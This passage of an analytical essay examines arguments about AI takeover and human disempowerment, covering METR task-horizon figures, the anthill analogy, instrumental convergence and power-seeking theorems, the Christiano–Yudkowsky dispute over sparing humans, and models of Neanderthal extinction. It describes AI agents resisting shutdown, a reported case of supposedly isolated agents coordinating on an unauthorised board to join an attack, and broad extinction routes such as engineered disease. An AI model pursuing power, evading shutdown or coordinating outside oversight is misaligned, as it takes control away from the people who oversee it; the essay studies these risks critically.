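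Copying may matter more than speed. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next generation has to be taught most of what the expert knows. A developer that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow, each with all the original's abilities. In Henrich's formula, this is like bringing the loss α close to zero, so even a small group would keep everything it had learned.

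The formula also contains β, the variation that produces improvements. If every copy were identical and did the same thing, β would also be zero, and a million copies would make no more progress than one. Real copies vary because they work on different problems and their output is partly random, but they are likely to share blind spots. Most models also do not learn permanently from their tasks, so unless a developer trains a new version, one copy's discoveries reach the others only through notes, files and messages.

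The measured ability of AI systems to work by themselves has risen quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since 2024, it had doubled about every 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

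A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly software problems with a clear goal and a way to check the answer, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace an employee for two days. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its set of tasks has too few long ones. Results are weaker in work with less definite goals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

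There is also some evidence on how well AI agents coordinate. METR (August 2026) investigated a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Few human organisations could bring together 700 strangers so quickly. But this was one run on one kind of task, and the number of messages does not show how much the agents gained by working together or whether they could keep a shared project going for months, as governments and companies do.

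AI systems already have several of the things that made humans powerful, including a large stock of inherited knowledge and the beginnings of large-scale cooperation. They do not have independent control of the physical resources that human power also depends on. People supply their chips and electricity, and companies and governments decide what the systems may connect to.

### The objection that intelligence is not power

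In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that many writers on superintelligence confuse it with intelligence. Modern people have almost the same biology as people in prehistory but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become another such tool and to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, since organisations need time to change how they work and are slow to trust new systems with dangerous tasks. Safety would then depend more on limiting the power of AI systems, through restricted permissions, monitoring and ways to shut them down, than on limiting their intelligence.

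Narayanan and Kapoor's history is persuasive, and the evidence on culture supports it, but it does not establish who will use the next set of tools. If tools and organisation gave humans their power, an AI system that could operate the same tools and run the same organisations could gain power in the same way. Carlsmith makes this point, noting that non-human agents can also form groups and develop technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people need not hand over those tools. Whether people would hold back depends on competition between companies and countries, so a study of prehistoric humans cannot settle the question.

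Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at some of the skills that bring power, namely forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. A year later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI had out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests, so the prediction may still be correct. But these results make it harder to argue that human experts are already close to the limit of persuasion.

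Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, supports the objection with wartime examples. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Turing helped break German codes, yet none of them gained much political power. Their discoveries strengthened leaders such as Roosevelt and Churchill, who were less brilliant but controlled the money, factories and armies needed to use those discoveries. A rogue AI would start with fewer resources than those scientists' governments had, and would have to take resources from people unwilling to give them up.

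The example shows that the cleverest person in a human society does not necessarily hold the most power, but it is a weaker guide to what happens between species. Fermi and Roosevelt differed far less from each other than either did from a gorilla, and they mostly wanted the same side to win. Fermi also could not make a hundred thousand copies of himself to staff the factories. If the United States had depended on such copies for all its research and production, and the copies had wanted something different from Roosevelt, his formal authority might not have been enough to control them.

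The review argues more convincingly that living things, wars and elections are so complicated that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time. Chess is a misleading comparison because both players see the whole board, know all the rules and begin with equal forces. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to learn how to design new forms of life from DNA, but the review gives good reason to doubt this. A slower takeover would give people more chances to notice and respond, but it might still succeed, just as humans came to dominate other species over thousands of years of trial and error.

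The review adds that people losing to a chess program could run their own copy and play its moves. Humans facing a rogue AI would likewise have other AIs to advise them, so the important gap would be between the best AI and people helped by the second best. Such help could make a great difference if rival systems remained close in ability. The advisers would also have to be trustworthy, which is uncertain if companies build them in similar ways and they share the same faults.

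### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) considers the most extreme use of power, the killing of all humans. In it, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which is known for its work on nuclear strategy, describes a project with an engineer and a mathematician. They set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and looked at nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

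They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and smoke from the fires would darken the sky less than the impact that ended the dinosaurs did. The war would be a catastrophe, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

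Disease was a more plausible route. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of germs could kill almost everyone, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable if it managed to have a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases made in secret. That is less than the weight of the plastic people produce each year.

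Vermeer's team found that an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after society collapsed. They judged this immensely difficult but not impossible, and thought people might unintentionally create an AI capable of all four.

This usefully corrects stories in which an AI kills everyone almost as soon as it decides to. It is much weaker evidence against disempowerment, because an AI that controlled industry and could run without people would already have taken most decisions away from humanity, whatever it did next. The last of the four conditions also becomes easier to meet as companies automate power stations, factories and repairs for commercial reasons.

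The condition about objectives is also open to doubt. Vermeer writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is hard to dispute for an attack with engineered germs. But people had no objective of exterminating the giant ground sloths, and many of the island birds lost since 1500 died out because settlers brought rats and cats with them. Humans would be much harder to eliminate by accident than an island bird, since there are over eight billion of them, spread across every continent, and they can understand a threat and respond to it. Large-scale changes to the air, water or climate are the most likely exception, because people could not escape them by moving.

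## Harm without hostility in the anthill comparison

The anthill comparison applies to AI the idea that a powerful party can destroy a weaker one without wishing it harm, because the weaker one lives where the powerful one wants to do something else. Settlers, for example, had nothing against the island birds that their rats and cats killed off.

### Who told it first

Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the anthill comparison in October 2015, while answering questions on Reddit. A teacher complained that the media presented Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI" and asked how he would describe it to a class. Hawking replied that the risk came from competence rather than malice. Few people step on ants out of hatred, he wrote, but someone in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood a valley even if there is an anthill in it. He asked people not to put humanity in the ants'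 position. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, told almost the same story in an interview for Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In his version, the planner finds the anthill just before turning on the water. Tegmark explained that the ants lose because the planner's goals "weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" and the planner was more powerful.

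It is unclear from the surviving record which man said it first. The magazine dates the interview only to its October 2015 issue, the same month as Hawking's answer. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, so the two may have shared the example. An undated page by the Future of Life Institute, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Hawking's sentence almost word for word without credit. Later writers usually credit Hawking, as Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* did in 2017.

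The idea is much older than the dam. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in 1989, de Garis (1990) imagined machines that run short of materials and remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species, meaning humans. He pointed out that people have "no qualms about killing mosquitos or cattle". Yudkowsky later wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The programmer John Walker quoted this line in a review on his website, Fourmilab (2013), and asked whether builders consider the wishes of the bacteria in the soil. Olson wrote about ants in *Machines Making People Look Like Ants*, a newspaper column probably from 2014. He felt benign towards the colony under his paving stones and buried it anyway.

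After Hawking, others used different building projects in the anthill comparison. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) used a motorway, and the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris used the construction of a building in *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?* (2016). Elon Musk used a road in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which he was promoting on Twitter in April 2018, according to *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018). According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk*, he said in the film that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "as a matter of course" if humanity were in the way. In a later interview, he called this a risk, not a prediction.

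Harris added that people do not hate ants and sometimes take care to step over them on the pavement, but still destroy a colony without a qualm when it seriously conflicts with something they want. So the builders in his version care a little about ants, but not enough to build somewhere else.

### What an objective leaves out

A planner that maximises a score picks whichever available option scores highest. If something does not affect the score, the planner will give it up for any gain, however small. The planner need not be hostile to ants or ignorant about them, since it could know everything about them and still have no reason to spare them.

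Suppose the planner has 100 hectares of land, all of it home to ants, and can flood x of them. Each extra hectare of water is worth less than the one before, so the energy is worth 10·ln(1 + x). The planner also puts a weight w on every hectare left to the ants. The total score is

V(x) = 10 ln(1 + x) + w(100 − x).

The planner keeps flooding as long as the next hectare adds more energy value than it takes from the ants. Flooding therefore stops where 10/(1 + x) = w, which gives x = 10/w − 1, unless the land runs out first.

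| Weight on the ants (w) | Hectares flooded | Hectares left | Value of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 46.2 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 46.1 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 51 | 39.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 91 | 23.0 |

A planner with no concern for the ants floods all 100 hectares. With a weight of 0.2, the ants keep just over half the land, and the planner gives up only about 15% of the energy value. But at any weight below 10/101, or about 0.099, the planner still floods everything. A planner with a weight of 0.05 cares about ants, as Harris's builders do, but the ants fare exactly as they would if the planner did not care at all.

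How many hectares the ants keep also depends on the shape of the energy curve. If every hectare of water were worth the same, about 0.46, a weight of 0.2 would save no land, because each hectare would be worth more flooded than left to the ants. A little concern protects the ants only when the planner begins to run out of good uses for more land. A large part of the later dispute about sparing humans is whether an AI would ever run out of uses for land or energy.

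Laws stop human planners from simply maximising a score by forbidding some options outright. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the reservoir would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Endangered Species Act protected the fish whatever the dam was worth. Congress exempted the dam from the Act the next year, and the valley was flooded. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers, and they later found more elsewhere. A fixed rule can protect something the planner's objective leaves out, but only while the people who make the rules keep it.

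People also harm animals that are not in their way, because they want something from them. Eden lists two examples under the heading of indifference, although the people involved paid the animals close attention. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters exterminated the sea mink of the North American coast for its fur. Yudkowsky's line about atoms also describes this kind of harm, although writers often quote it beside the anthill. Humans are less likely to be harmed this way than by being in the way, since a capable industry could get everything in human bodies more easily from rock, air and seawater.

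A more serious possibility is that machines would change the conditions people need to live. In the VICE interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, de Garis suggested that machines might decide oxygen was bad for their circuits and get rid of it. The example is fanciful, but it shows a difference that the anthill story omits. Ants breathe the same air as people and tolerate similar temperatures, so people protect ants to some extent when they protect themselves. A machine that needed neither air nor food would not have that reason to keep the planet habitable.

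Eden adds that a wider gap in intelligence makes the stronger party more indifferent, but human behaviour fits this badly. People treat pigs far worse than they treat many less intelligent animals, and wealthy countries spend heavily to protect rare frogs and beetles. How people treat an animal seems to depend more on what they want from it and whether they like it than on how much less intelligent it is than they are.

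### Why different goals could lead to the same conflict

In Hawking's story, the dam has to go where the ants live. It is less obvious why an AI's projects would conflict with human life, as a biologist pointed out to Hawking in the same Reddit session. The biologist wrote that species compete for territory and resources because natural selection has favoured the ones that reproduce most, and that nobody has selected AI systems in this way. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goal, but he expected it to seek survival and more resources as a step towards whatever goal it had, which could harm people "whose resources get taken away".

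Hawking took this from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had set out the first full version of what Bostrom later named instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even an AI with a harmless goal, such as playing chess, could behave harmfully unless its designers took care to prevent it. A chess program that could plan in the wider world would have the same reason as Russell's coffee robot to disable its off switch, and it would play better with more computers. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, not urges or feelings. His list includes self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources, and protecting the system's own goals from change.

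In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the list into a general thesis and named five means that would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's goals may be the least obvious. An agent that wants many paper clips can predict that it would make fewer if it had another goal, so it has a reason to resist having its goal changed. Bostrom had used the paper-clip example since 2003, when he described a machine that converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories.

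Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. In a simple case, a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or avoid this and settle in one of three rooms. If the rewards for being off and for each room are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the four states has a one-in-four chance of being the best. In three cases out of four, the robot's best plan is therefore to avoid being switched off. With 99 rooms, this would be true in 99 cases out of 100.

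The theorem holds even if the rewards are not random. For any assignment of rewards to states, we can consider every version made by swapping the rewards around. For each version in which "off" is the best state, exchanging its reward with a room's gives a version in which the room is best. So staying on is optimal in at least as many versions as shutting down. Turner and colleagues extended this to any choice where one option's long-run outcomes include a copy of the other's and additional outcomes. If an agent cares enough about the distant future, keeping the larger set within reach is optimal in at least half of the versions. Turner and colleagues call having many good outcomes within reach "power".

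This is a real result that needs no assumption about fear or ambition, but its scope is narrow. It describes agents that follow the best possible plan in a world they fully understand, and training does not produce perfect planners. It also counts goals as if every rearrangement of rewards were equally relevant, but developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner himself has since warned that readers could mistake a theorem about optimal plans for a forecast of what training will produce. Avoiding an off switch is also a much smaller step for the robot than taking control of the building.

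The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whom nobody knows what she wants for its own sake. He drew her desires at random and asked which choices would become more likely merely because she was rational. He found that Sia would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep her present desires intact, or give her more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including gathering resources, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

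Gallow and Turner agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, since both find a preference for keeping options open. More resources often mean more options, so Gallow's third tendency could still favour acquiring them in many practical situations. But his assumption that an agent's desires are completely random makes his argument less useful for prediction. Such an agent is as likely to dislike a world full of its own factories as to like it, whereas AI companies aim for systems that finish tasks, and money, computers and time help with most tasks. Assuming random desires may therefore understate the danger from a system that pursues tasks single-mindedly, and overstate it for a system whose developers have given it some respect for other people's property.

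David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that a tendency to seek power need not lead to catastrophe. In his work on instrumental convergence, including *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he separates three claims: that more power would help with many goals, that agents would therefore try to get some, and that they would try to get so much that humanity would permanently lose control. The first claim is nearly obvious and the theorems bear on the second, but only the third describes a disaster. Nearly everyone could use more money, for example, yet few people rob banks, because they have other values and might get caught.

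Defenders of the thesis can answer that people have these other values and an AI might not. An agent with an open-ended goal, like making as many paper clips as possible, never reaches a point where more resources stop being useful. This is correct about such an agent, but the argument now depends on the assumption that the AI's goal is open-ended and nothing else constrains it. Eden, who accepts that AI is dangerous, makes a similar point about Omohundro's argument, which applies to self-improving systems that maximise a utility function. The fear of capture also depends on how capable the AI is, since a weak system gains more by cooperating with people than by fighting them.

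In the flooding example, instrumental convergence is a reason to expect almost any planner to place some value on land, whatever its final goals. It can't be used to estimate the size of w, which depends on the goals AI systems acquire in training.

### Ants and gorillas today

Although people have flooded and paved over many anthills, ants as a whole are doing well. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues (2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 2.5 million for each person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined. Someone could fairly conclude that life in a world run by humans is not so bad for ants.

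Ants survive alongside people in large part because they are small and numerous. They live in places people have no use for, and many kinds do well in gardens, fields and cities. Humans are large animals that need a lot of land and energy, and extinctions have hit large animals far harder than small ones. Ants also benefit from the limits of the human economy. People farm almost half the world's habitable land, but they have neither the means nor a reason to use all of the rest. A machine industry that kept growing might use much more.

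The figures also cover ants in general, and the survival of quadrillions of other ants doesn't help the one colony in the story. If a superintelligence treated humanity as people treat ants, the species might well survive while individual cities lost their water or farmland to some project.

Mountain gorillas make a better case for optimism, because people protect them on purpose. By the early 1980s, hunting and farming had reduced the population in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa to about 250. Surveyors counted 604 there in 2015–16 and another 459 in the Bwindi forest to the north in 2018, for a total of 1,063. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

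This recovery took constant work. Martha Robbins and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, compared gorilla groups that were used to people with groups that were not. Guards followed the groups that were used to people every day, and vets treated animals that were sick or caught in snares. Those groups grew by about 4% a year over four decades, while the others, which had only ordinary park protection, shrank by about 0.7% a year. Leaving the gorillas alone was apparently not enough to save them, because they shared the region with people who wanted to use the forest for other things.

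Most other primates have not had such help. In 2025, the newsletter Transformer reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and complained that it gave no compelling explanation of why humans "keep monkeys around". A reader replied that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species, and that people had mostly valued monkeys less than the timber and farmland their forests could provide. The survey behind that reply, by Alejandro Estrada and colleagues (2017), found that about 60% of primate species were threatened with extinction and about 75% had shrinking populations. Western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous kind of gorilla, declined by about 2.7% a year between 2005 and 2013, according to Samantha Strindberg and colleagues (2018), although about 360,000 remained.

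Even the mountain gorillas' success does not show that gorillas have any control. They did not negotiate the boundaries of their parks, and they could not stop governments from letting in farmers or oil companies. Humans who lived comfortably under machines on the same terms would still be disempowered, and their comfort would last only as long as the machines' preferences stayed the same.

The treatment of gorillas and ants counts against the strong claim that a more powerful party with other aims always eliminates the weaker one. People have at times made real sacrifices for animals that have no power over them, although the protection of mountain gorillas is not entirely generous, since tourists pay a great deal to see them. Given this mixed record, the outcome for humans would depend on how much a superintelligence cared about them and how much it would have to give up to spare them.

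### The price of sparing humans

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that keeping humans alive would take only a minute fraction of what a superintelligence could eventually command. He was responding to Soares's essay *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?*, which held that a superintelligence would put the matter and energy that people depend on to other uses. In Christiano's view, an AI that cared about people very slightly, enough to devote a millionth or even a trillionth of its resources to them, would have reason to let them live. He thought this much concern was plausible because humans show some kindness to weaker creatures and AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human behaviour.

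A rough calculation supports his argument. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than one part in two billion. Suppose an AI values the Sun's whole output at 1 and the survival of humanity at v. If sparing humanity meant giving up only the Earth's sunlight, the AI would do so whenever v was greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that could reach other stars would give up an even smaller share of the energy available to it.

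Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. Earth receives a small fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $77. Arnault will not give $77 to everyone who asks merely because he can afford it. He would need a reason to want to, and Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence would have none. He thinks v in the calculation is zero, so a superintelligence would not spare the sunlight however little it lost by doing so.

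The Arnault comparison refutes the claim that an AI would spare people just because it was rich, but not Christiano's argument, which assumes an AI that already cares about people a little. Arnault's family pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, so he does spend small parts of his fortune on things he values. The disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would value human survival at all.

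Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for humans would be aimed at the right thing. He sees human kindness as a particular product of human evolution, and an AI's nearest equivalent might differ from it in ways that matter enormously to people. The AI might be satisfied with stored records of human brains, or with creatures that resembled people but were easier to please. The way people treat dogs makes this worry more plausible. Many people love dogs, yet breeders have produced flat-faced ones that struggle to breathe. Christiano's argument requires the AI to care at least slightly about what existing people want, not just about having something human-like around.

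The sunlight figure also understates how much an AI would initially have to give up to keep Earth habitable. A superintelligence would begin on Earth with no solar collectors in space, so the planet would be nearly everything it had. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe machines building factories and power plants until waste heat makes the surface too hot for people. To avoid this, the AI would have to grow more slowly or move industry into space sooner, while its resources were still limited enough for the sacrifice to be noticeable. The delay could be trivial to a patient AI that expects to exist for billions of years, but an AI racing a rival could not risk waiting.

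Western lowland gorillas are declining, and people have not protected them even though doing so would cost a tiny share of the world's income. But humanity is not a single agent. The people who would prefer to keep the gorillas are mostly not the ones who hunt them or clear the forest, and a poor farmer would lose a much larger share of income by leaving the forest alone. A single AI in secure control could act on a slight preference without persuading anyone. Many competing AIs would be in a position more like ours.

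Even if sparing people took few resources, that would not protect them during a struggle for control, either. Christiano thinks such a conflict would be a likely reason if AI systems killed most humans. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. These estimates imply roughly even odds that most humans would survive a takeover, even with AI systems that are slightly kind and could spare people with few resources.

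## What the disappearance of the Neanderthals shows about competition

Writers use the Neanderthals as an example of competition between near equals, in which modern humans may have needed only a slight advantage, or none, to prevail. Neanderthals made tools and hunted large animals across Europe and western Asia for at least 300,000 years before they disappeared.

People use the Neanderthals as a warning about AI mostly in online debates and interviews. Ngo and Carlsmith do not rely on the example in their formal versions of the case. Those who do use it have therefore rarely had to say which explanation of the disappearance they accept, although the rival explanations have very different implications for AI.

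### Neanderthals in the debate about AI

On an online forum, a writer argued that AI systems would be unlikely to seize power by force because violence is costly, peaceful trade is often a better deal, and AI systems would not all be on the same side. A commenter replied that the same was true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Attacking Neanderthals was dangerous because they had a strong motive to fight back, and trade would have avoided that danger. Modern humans had no common leader and probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still went extinct, in the commenter's view largely because of modern humans. The commenter added that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, and that their population might be larger than ours and grow faster.

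The writer replied by agreeing that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. The writer had meant to dispute only the much stronger claim that this happens by default unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values.

This is a fair reply, since a single case can show that something is possible but not that it is normal. But the commenter's narrower point still holds. If modern humans did cause the extinction, the risks of violence, the chance to trade and a lack of unity on the stronger side do not reliably protect the weaker side.

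A thought experiment from a similar debate suggests the opposite. Suppose scientists brought Neanderthals back, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and let them join our society. Eventually there would be enough of them to defeat everyone else if they united. Its proposer doubted that they would exterminate humanity, even if their values differed from ours, and thought anyone predicting this should explain how and why it would happen. Predictions of extinction by AI should meet the same standard. Someone else replied that a takeover was reasonably likely but extinction was not, and that a Neanderthal takeover did not sound very bad.

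The story is reassuring partly because the revived Neanderthals would be people. They would grow up among us, need the same air and food, and probably have friends among modern humans. Each would take many years to raise. An AI system might differ in all these ways, so the story supports optimism about AI only to the extent that AI systems would resemble the revived Neanderthals.

### A small and scattered population

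The last Neanderthals disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, at different times in different regions. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) puts their overlap with modern humans at 6,000 years or more in Europe, and up to 20,000 years if the Levant is included. Estimates of the total Neanderthal population range from about 5,000 to 70,000. Neanderthal DNA also suggests that they lived in small, isolated groups. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from Siberia were about as closely related as half-siblings, and another Siberian Neanderthal probably lived in a group of no more than 60.

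The last Neanderthals in Europe were also closely related to one another. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* combines archaeological finds with mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. It traces most late Neanderthals in Europe to a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, after the Neanderthals' range had shrunk.

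In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without competition from modern humans. They gave the Neanderthals in their model the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so as not to assume that Neanderthals were inferior. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals, doing ten runs of 10,000 years for each setting.

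Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to wipe out a Neanderthal population. If Neanderthals carried as many harmful genes as people do today, only populations that started with 50 members were at risk. For inbreeding to end the whole species, a hundred separate bands would all have had to be unlucky enough to die out from it.

The Allee effect was much more dangerous. This is the tendency of a thinly spread population to reproduce more slowly, because mates and helpers are harder to find. Vaesen and colleagues modelled the share of women who give birth each year as

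E = 0.33 × N/(N + A),

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. Without the effect, a third of women give birth each year, or one birth per woman every three years. In a population of 1,000 with A at 301, the share falls to about a quarter, or one birth every four years. All ten simulated populations then died out. Since average intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, the Neanderthals would not have needed an unusually low birth rate to disappear.

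A small drop in child survival could also have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. In the model from *Living on the edge*, a drop of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children leads to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a drop of 0.4% does so in about 10,000 years. *Living on the edge* also suggests that violence between Neanderthals and modern humans could explain only local losses, because Neanderthals were spread so thinly.

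These models show that a small population could die out from small causes, but nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or for modern humans. Bad luck alone also doesn't easily explain the timing, because Neanderthals had lived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years. If they had been equally likely to die out at any point in 300,000 years, the chance of this happening during the 6,000 years they overlapped with modern humans in Europe would be about 1 in 50. Vaesen and colleagues acknowledge that modern humans may have sped up the process simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another.

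The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin object to treating population size as a separate cause. Populations are small and scattered for reasons such as poor food, a harsh climate or strong rivals, and in any actual extinction these act together. Their objection weakens the claim that small numbers alone caused the Neanderthals' extinction, but not the finding that slight additional pressure could have been enough to cause it.

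### Replacement without an advantage

Modern humans could also have replaced the Neanderthals by chance. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modeled Europe as a fixed number of territories with one band of people in each. In the model, neither species is better at surviving or spreading. At every step a randomly chosen band dies out, and an offshoot of another randomly chosen band takes its territory. Occasionally a band arrives from Africa and may take the empty territory instead.

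If people migrate only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always disappear in the end. The number of modern human bands in Europe drifts up and down and may fall to zero many times, but new migrants can always start again. If the Neanderthal bands die out, there are no other Neanderthals to replace them.

Kolodny and Feldman compared the model's timing with the archaeological record, assuming an overlap of 12,000 years. If Europe had room for 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could rule the model out only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, because the replacement would then have taken too long. When they allowed migration in both directions, with migrants equally common each way and ten times as many bands in Africa, the Neanderthals won only about one time in ten.

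"Without an advantage" here means only that no band was better than any other. Modern humans still had a larger population behind them and kept arriving. The model also assumes that both species wanted the same territories, which Vaesen and colleagues consider unproven. Kolodny and Feldman present the model as a baseline for judging other explanations, and they do not claim that the two species were equally fit. Their result undermines the common inference that modern humans must have been superior because they won.

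### Absorption through interbreeding

The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, because they had children with modern humans. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) used more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes to date most of the Neanderthal DNA in modern humans to interbreeding between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

Genes had also passed from modern humans to Neanderthals, much earlier. *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (Li, Comi and colleagues, 2024) looked for modern human DNA in Neanderthal genomes. Modern humans were more genetically varied, so stretches of DNA inherited from them should be unusually diverse. By this method, a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had about 2.5% modern human DNA and one from the Altai mountains in Siberia about 3.7%. Smithsonian Magazine dates the first of two episodes of gene flow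 to 200,000–250,000 years ago and the second to 100,000–120,000 years ago.

This borrowed DNA had made Neanderthals look more varied, and therefore more numerous, than they were. After correcting for it, Li and colleagues lowered the estimate of the Neanderthal population by about 20%. They think this population shrank and was eventually absorbed into ours. In Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, Joshua Akey, the senior author, compares modern humans to waves slowly wearing away a beach.

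Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculated how long absorption could take. In each round of immigration, modern humans replace a fraction χ of a Neanderthal group, and everyone then interbreeds. After j rounds, the remaining share of Neanderthal gene variants is

q = (1 − χ)^j.

If immigrants make up 5% of the group in each round of immigration, and rounds are 100 years apart, only 0.5% of the Neanderthal genetic variants remain after about 10,300 years. Amadei and colleagues found that immigrant fractions between 0.8% and 8% could produce nearly complete replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years. The model assumes an unlimited supply of immigrants, but it doesn't require either group to kill the other or have any advantage.

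The genomes fit this model poorly. If modern humans had steadily diluted the Neanderthals, later Neanderthals should have had more DNA from modern humans than earlier ones. The Vindija Neanderthal lived much later than the Altai one but had less of this DNA. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that the last recognisable Neanderthals came from unusually isolated groups. That is possible, but it makes the model hard to test, because any late Neanderthal with little modern human DNA could count as an exception. Interbreeding certainly happened, and it probably contributed to the disappearance, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

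### Competition for the same food

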